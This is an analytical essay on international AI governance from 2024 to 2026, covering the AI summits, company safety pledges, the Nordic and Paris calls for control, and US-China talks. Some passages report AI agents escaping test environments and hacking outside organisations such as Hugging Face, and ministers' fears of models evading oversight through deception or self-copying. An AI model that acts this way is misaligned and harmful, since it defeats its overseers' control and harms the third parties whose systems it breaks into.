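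The ministers still warned of severe risks in a statement that 27 countries signed the day after ten leaders adopted the shorter declaration. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the statement. The ministers named two kinds of risk: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

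Governments have to decide what would trigger a pause before they can agree to one, so the plan for thresholds is the closest these summits have come to preparing a limit. The Korean summit isn't fully independent evidence, though, because Britain co-chaired it and brought its own agenda.

### What became of the company pledges

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the French summit, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own threshold, which on paper is a conditional pause that doesn't require any government's consent.

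About ten of the sixteen companies, including Naver and Canada's Cohere, had published a framework by the time the Paris summit opened, although xAI's was only a draft. Mistral, the host country's champion, missed the deadline.

The frameworks that did appear let each company set its own thresholds and change them later. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company with such a clause holds back only while its competitors do, and the same temptation to abandon restraint keeps Barrett's coalitions small.

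Nobody can rule on whether a company has kept the pledge, either. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing safety details. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

### Investment and refusals in Paris

France openly used its summit to promote its AI industry. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, including between €30 billion and €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen added a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. In a television interview the day before the summit, Macron told viewers to download Mistral's chatbot rather than ChatGPT.

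The summit statement's priorities include access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and human rights, and its main new project is a platform for AI in the public interest (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, but the statement omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

Two phrases in the statement would have suited Mistral. The signatories favoured open models, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its own. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration", which in AI mostly means dominance by a few American companies. But a country with no AI company would also have good reasons to want cheap open models and more suppliers, so the wording doesn't prove that France drafted it to help Mistral.

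The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement, for seemingly opposite reasons. Singh and colleagues report that Britain thought the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. Vice President JD Vance complained in his speech that Europe's excessive regulation could hold back innovation, and he wanted the talks to focus on opportunity.

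Britain's explanation looks less convincing after the New Delhi summit, where Britain signed a declaration that does even less about global governance and has nothing specific on national security. Britain took the same side as Washington both times, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that relations with the Trump administration mattered more than the wording.

### Indian models and American exports in New Delhi

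India used its summit partly to launch domestic AI products. ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) describes two Sarvam models, the larger with 105 billion parameters, and a 17-billion-parameter model from BharatGen. A third developer, Gnani.ai, introduced a system for voice services. All three belong to the IndiaAI Mission, which is worth ₹10,000 crore, or a little over $1 billion, according to Kanchwala's *AI Summit 2026* (2026). News On AIR's *Union Minister Pradhan lauds roll-out of AI models by Sarvam and BharatGen* (2026) reports that the education minister called the launches a defining moment on the way to self-reliance.

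Nobody claimed these were frontier models. In Outlook Business' *Sarvam Gnani AI launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI summit*, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan said that sovereignty matters much more than building the biggest models.

The investment figures were much larger, and harder to believe. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion within two years, according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* reports that he claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone. The two biggest pledges Nolan lists are $110 billion over seven years from Reliance and its telecoms arm, and $100 billion by 2035 from Adani. If both companies spent evenly, they would contribute about $51 billion in the first two years, so the minister was probably counting money promised for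 much later.

The American delegation also used the summit to promote its country's exports. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the delegates that the United States wanted each of their countries to have sovereign AI built from American components. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the National Champions Initiative, under which the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the packages of chips, cloud services and models that it helps American firms export. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* interprets the offer as a sign that Washington was willing to adapt its pitch to local needs.

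A government whose national champion is part of an American package gains an industry to defend when somebody proposes a treaty limit. It gains little ability to break the limit, because Washington could cut off the parts. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) promised of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." The Fable 5 restriction came less than four months later and made that promise less credible, although it covered a model rather than a data centre.

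### How ninety countries came to agree

The New Delhi text has seven parts, on subjects such as skills, science, energy and access to computing. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The closest thing to a safety measure is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared online collection of testing tools. Singh and colleagues report that the working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", so the word "safety" may have been dropped during drafting.

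The word "governance" is also missing from India's text. The Paris signatories had promised to start a UN dialogue on AI governance. In New Delhi, Kratsios named that dialogue as one of several forums with "a general atmosphere of fear" and said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. India's text left out the dialogue and added a promise to respect national sovereignty, and this time the United States signed. China and Russia also signed.

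India wanted every major power to sign the summit statement, so the most reluctant one set the terms, as in Tsebelis' veto player model. By 2026 the United States would accept very little. India got the signatures it wanted, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the text contained no concrete commitments.

The company pledges shrank too. Thirteen firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* also lists the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket among the signatories. The firms promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. These measures are useful, especially to Indian users, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

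Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, told Nolan that any commitments were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less impressed, saying that participants had discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

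### Whether the champions changed the agenda

The 2023 Bletchley Park summit suggests that having companies to promote is not enough to make a host push safety aside. The summit focused on safety even though Britain had a stronger AI industry then than India had in 2026, and its ministers were just as keen on growth. Britain's case may differ because Google DeepMind was already at the frontier and had less to fear from rules than a company behind it, like Mistral or Sarvam. But Naver and Samsung were also behind the frontier, and they signed the Seoul commitments.

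The change of government in Washington is the usual alternative explanation. It accounts for the American refusal in Paris and probably for the missing words in New Delhi. But it came too late to explain why France planned a different kind of summit. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 already called the French meeting the "AI Action Summit", eight months before Donald Trump returned to office.

Wider participation is also part of the explanation. The number of endorsing countries tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, and most of the newcomers worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed their concern in Paris when he warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the UN transcript. Yet India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Bletchley text, and their ministers signed the more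 detailed warnings in Seoul. Governments with other priorities will apparently sign a safety text when the host proposes one.

The host's choice of subject matters a good deal, but it need not result from having a national model. India wanted AI to reach farmers, clinics and schools, and it presented the summit as the first in the Global South. A government that bought all its models abroad could have set the same agenda. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, as ThePrint notes, so it had already contributed to the turn away from safety.

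Governments were also changing their approach to AI at home, and most of these changes would probably have happened without any summits. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act intended partly to help innovation.

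The remaining accusation is fairly modest. France and India clearly used their summits to attract money and advertise national models, and some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Four summits are too few to separate the effect of that motive from the effects of the others, which all pushed in the same direction after early 2025.

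### What the series leaves for a later agreement

The summits can't test the veto hypothesis directly, because nobody's consent is necessary for a declaration without obligations. When the United States and Britain stayed out in Paris, 58 countries went ahead. (The list later reached 61, by the count in Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*.)

The summits are relevant to the broker hypothesis because hosting gave each government control over the agenda for about a year. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) describes South Korea as an important facilitator of international discussions. But no host had a sovereign frontier program, and there is no sign that a better national model would have won more signatures for India or the two that France lacked.

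Some results of the meetings would be useful to treaty negotiators. American and Chinese officials endorsed the same text at Bletchley Park and again in New Delhi, and the people who handle AI in dozens of governments now know one another. The first two summits also led to the testing institutes. According to a government statement on the UK Parliament site, Bletchley Park also produced a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

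Bengio's panel gives governments a common set of facts before they negotiate, as the test-ban seismologists did. Unlike the seismologists, the panel assesses only AI's capabilities and risks, not how an inspector would check a data centre.

The summits have produced no cap, pause or inspections, and none of the promised thresholds. One reason is that the series has no permanent secretariat and each host chooses a new theme, so a task that one meeting assigns to the next can lapse. The members of the Montreal Protocol also began with a modest agreement, but they kept meeting under the same treaty and could tighten it.

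### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". (The Paris Call of November 2026 came from a separate meeting.) The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority brings back the word "safe", but in a subordinate position.

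As host of the 2027 summit, Switzerland comes close to providing the comparison missing from the first four summits, because it has a national model, the open-source Apertus, but no company trying to sell it. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and rules out any sponsor influence over the agenda.

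Even without a national champion, the Swiss government wants its summit to promote the country and its industry. When the Federal Council first explained why it wanted a summit, it hoped to strengthen Switzerland's position as a research and innovation hub. According to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*, Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, wants to keep regulation to a minimum.

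Members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament have asked for something more ambitious, focused on global AI risks and with results that others can verify. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, reports in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting their motion. He wants countries to negotiate rules for the most dangerous AI in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel. The invitations go mainly to ministers rather than heads of government, which might suit detailed work better, or might mean that nobody present can make a large concession.

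Andrey's argument for Switzerland as a broker rests mostly on the country's trustworthiness, its precision and Geneva's long experience of mediation. He mentions Apertus as a contribution to a shared research centre and doesn't suggest that it would impress Washington or Beijing. Swissinfo reported from New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028. With its state-owned Falcon models, it will have more to sell than Switzerland.

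## The AI diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments began discussing control of AI before the Geneva summit. In September 2026 Norway and Finland published a call for international oversight of frontier models, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue. In November France collected signatures for a declaration on AI safety. These talks are a real-world test of both hypotheses, because some of the governments that started them had national AI programs and others had nothing comparable.

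Events that summer had given them a reason to act. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI said in July its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development.

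### The call from Norway and Finland

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. They want companies to test every model before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expert evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI passes capability thresholds.

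Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites, and both superpowers were among its founders. The September proposal, by contrast, is non-binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Ministers promised in Seoul in 2024 to work on such thresholds, but governments still don't have them. The signatories also didn't ask for a slowdown.

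The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories but covers only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Some newspapers counted 21 countries. Six of the 20 are Nordic or Baltic states, and the others include Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye.

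Of the ten countries with prominent national programs, only Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates were on the first list. Stanciuc (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees. South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland were also missing. Other leaders could still add their names, but ChannelNews reported on 24 September that France had not signed (*Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale*, 2026).

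ChannelNews suspected that France and the other absentees might not object in principle, and that some might prefer to launch their own text. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would rather develop standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Neither explanation involves protecting a national laboratory.

The 20 signatories can't do much alone. The United States and China hold about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the signatories have less than 18 per cent between them. They also couldn't bring the proposed middle-power treaty into force, because it would need countries with 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its people, and they have about 15 per cent of the output and 6 per cent of the people.

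Governments could still require testing of any model sold in their own countries. The European Union already has the legal power to demand access to such models, and AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues that governments should start there. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on undisturbed. He thinks that strictly enforcing existing European law and computer crime laws, with fines in the billions or prison for executives, would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. His objection is a good one for testing and liability, but it doesn't solve the problem of a laboratory that trains a dangerous model in a country whose government doesn't want to enforce anything.

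Norway and Finland organised all this without prominent AI programs, much as Ireland started the talks on nuclear proliferation without having nuclear weapons. The Nordic proposal was influential for a text with so little backing. Seven weeks later, the governments and companies that signed the French declaration cited it as part of the groundwork for their declaration.

### What the Paris signatories promised

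France had been seeking a leading role since at least June, when it hosted the G7 summit of wealthy democracies in Evian a few days after the Fable 5 restriction. President Macron urged the other members to regulate advanced AI together and pleaded with the United States to share its best models. *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an AP report in Broadband Breakfast, adds that he promised more money for French AI so that France wouldn't be left behind if cooperation failed.

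Macron was therefore using the national program as insurance in case the cooperation he wanted failed. This is reasonable for France, but if many governments did the same, each would have less reason to make concessions for a deal.

On 9 November Macron gathered about 50 people, most of them by video. They included heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six governments signed that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, and four research or campaign groups.

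Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were on the list by the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The list no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI and now had nine governments and nine companies.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China had not signed either. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered the expertise of her country's AI safety institute but stressed that governments could monitor models in different ways.

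The governments and companies promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The framework would cover loss of control and misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories also want better systems for reporting incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

In Paris, the companies promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to build ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". Covering those stages is a useful addition, since the July break-ins happened during tests rather than after release. But the companies didn't agree on when they would shut a model down, whereas in Seoul, companies had promised to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold.

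The promise to work with outside evaluators is weaker than it looks, because companies will support them only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If it did so again, both companies could comply and still claim to be keeping their promise, so a company's signature can't fully replace that of the government it answers to.

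CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. The Canadian government's copy of the declaration calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management; the French and Dutch copies also include verification. None of the detailed commitments provides for inspecting a data centre.

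The criticism is fair if the aim was to restrain the companies. The declaration could still help later negotiations, which would go more smoothly if governments already classified incidents and reported test results the same way.

### Washington and Beijing

The most important talks involved only the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, and the White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries would also set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. The announcement did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to reveal (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

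Trump made clear that he didn't want to go much further, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, described the next steps in a speech on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met the following week at China's summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

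After that meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, reported that neither government had put this in a written statement. The White House had published the affirmation by President Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but Bessent's account is the only public one from an official.

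The meaning of "involved" is also unclear. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision, but few people would find that reassuring. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He supports the understanding but thinks nobody has worked out in enough detail how an AI error might start or widen a war.

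Washington and Beijing didn't need any other country's consent for any of this, and they went ahead without waiting for France or India, whose models didn't prevent the talks. This is only weak evidence against the veto hypothesis, because a warning channel between two countries works just as well whatever a third country is training. A long pause would work less well if a third country kept training, because that country could use the time to catch up.

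The talks are better evidence that reducing the number of parties doesn't guarantee a serious agreement. Two governments negotiated alone, as the three nuclear powers did in Geneva from 1958, and they produced a channel for emergencies and an unwritten understanding. The obstacle was Trump's position, which is close to 100 on the earlier scale of caps, where 100 means no limit. Closing every other country's national program would not create a range of caps that both governments would accept.

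He could change his position, or his successor could take a different one. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### China's new organization

China is also building its own international body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to an opinion article in Daily Sabah (2026), the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 member and no Western European country. Any sovereign state can join.

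China is mostly offering practical help. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, along with regional cooperation centres. This appeals to governments that other AI forums have left out. According to a 2024 UN report, 118 countries, mainly poorer ones, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

This is the best recent example of a country's strong AI industry helping it bring governments together. A country without one would have less to teach, and Chinese companies publish many of the open-weight models that poorer countries can use cheaply. But the new members haven't agreed to any restraints. The organization has no binding standards and no way to raise a budget, and some members' parliaments haven't yet approved joining.

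Joining one group hasn't kept countries out of other talks. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa helped found China's organization in July and signed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September. Neither commitment required them to give anything up, so supporting both was easy. Pax Silica's condition on membership could make such choices harder if Washington enforced it.

### The Security Council and a framework convention

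France called a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI for 23 September. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted to strengthen safeguards without delay and organise global governance of the technology. France could propose the meeting because it has had a permanent seat on the Council since 1945, well before it had nuclear weapons or an AI developer such as Mistral.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, advised the Council to begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let governments see what frontier models can do and check that others keep their promises. His plan leaves open the harder question of how to move from these agreements to a limit that some members oppose.

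The two leading powers took very different public positions. Kratsios, speaking for the White House, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". China may well be more favourable to such a framework, as its statement suggests. But if every country had to agree, the United States could veto the framework, and it had just spoken against global governance. China could therefore support the framework without much risk of having to accept limits soon.

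Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a different approach a few days later when he asked the UN to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change. Governments that sign a framework convention agree on general aims and regular meetings, then negotiate specific limits in separate protocols. The Montreal Protocol, for example, followed a framework convention signed in Vienna in 1985.

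A convention would give the talks the permanence that the AI summits lack, and reluctant governments could join before anyone had agreed on limits. But it might never lead to limits, and members could stay out of any that it did produce. The United States ratified the climate convention but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions limits under it.

A majority in the General Assembly could open a treaty for signature without American approval, as it did with the 1996 test ban despite India's objection. That would be enough to create an institution of the kind Støre described. But the institution couldn't inspect American data centres, which contain most of the chips, without the American government's permission.

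The UN already has a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it set up in 2025. On the day of the September call, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and needed to change. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and asked experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel.

### Britain's turn at the G20

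Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would lead efforts towards a global AI agreement, and he wants AI to be a main subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain should use its position to coordinate the middle powers, which have begun to see the need for coordination. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had called at Chatham House for a coalition of like-minded countries that would both build and govern AI.

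Burnham has offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute rather than a British model. The institute's testing experience is a better qualification for this job than most national programs would be, though it could lose its access to American models.

The G20 has advantages over the September signatories. Its members include the United States, China and eight of the ten countries with prominent programs, all but Switzerland and the Emirates. Norway and Finland don't belong to it. But the group works by consensus, so unless the United States changes its position, Britain will have to choose between an ambitious text and an American signature, as India did in New Delhi.

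Trump and Xi will probably meet before Britain takes over, since the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they agree on more there, Burnham could try to extend their terms to other countries. Otherwise, he may be better off helping a smaller group prepare inspections and standards while it waits.

### Who convened, who signed and who stayed out

None of these texts caps compute or stops anyone from training a model, so governments could sign them without risking their laboratories. The talks are therefore better evidence of who can bring governments together than of who would block such limits.

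| State | National AI program | September call (first list) | Paris Call (by 10 November) | Part in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads the frontier | No | No | Dialogue with China; attended the Paris meeting |
| China | Close behind | No | No | Dialogue with the United States; promotes its own organization |
| France | Behind the frontier | No | Yes | Convened the Paris and Security Council meetings |
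| Britain | American-owned laboratory | No | Yes | Plans a G20 agreement |
| Canada | Behind the frontier | Yes | Yes | Signed both |
| Germany | Behind the frontier | Yes | No | Signed one |
| Japan | Behind the frontier | No | Yes | Signed one |
| United Arab Emirates | Behind the frontier | Yes | No | Signed one |
| India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland | Behind the frontier | No | No | Signed neither |
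| Norway, Finland | None prominent | Yes | Yes | Launched the September call |
| Netherlands, Bahrain | None prominent | Yes | Yes | Signed both |
| Singapore | None prominent | Yes | No | Proposed a framework convention |
| Sierra Leone | None prominent | No | Yes | Signed one |

Having a national AI lab doesn't predict a country's convening power very well. France had Mistral, but Norway and Finland got more than twice as many countries to sign their call without such a lab. France did attract leading AI companies, which Norway and Finland hadn't asked to sign. Mistral may have helped attract them, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already come to Evian in June for a meeting that France hosted as chair of the G7. France's G7 chairmanship and Security Council seat explain its convening power at least as well as Mistral does.

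For signing, the fairest comparison is among countries of similar weight. Apart from the United States and China, 17 countries belong to the G20.

| G20 countries | Number | Signed in September | Signed in Paris | Signed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a prominent program | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Without one | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In September, countries with programs signed at almost the same rate as countries without them, and would have been ahead if India and South Korea had signed. In Paris the difference looks larger. Of the 16 countries other than France, the host, three signed, and all three had programs. If the signatures were random, all three would come from countries with programs about 6 per cent of the time.

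But Britain, Canada and Japan are also all members of the G7, and none of the program owners outside the G7 signed. Macron may simply have invited the governments he had been talking to since June. There are too few countries to separate these explanations, and the governments didn't decide independently. The Norwegian and Danish prime ministers can call each other, for example, and contact of that kind probably explains more of the signatures than how many chips each country has.

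Having a program doesn't reliably predict staying out of an agreement. Seven of the ten program owners were missing in September, but three of those signed in Paris seven weeks later. France and Britain apparently wanted an agreement of their own more than they wanted to avoid one. Neither hypothesis anticipates the problem that several governments now want to be the broker, each with its own text and forum. A government that dislikes one proposal can always say it is waiting for the next.
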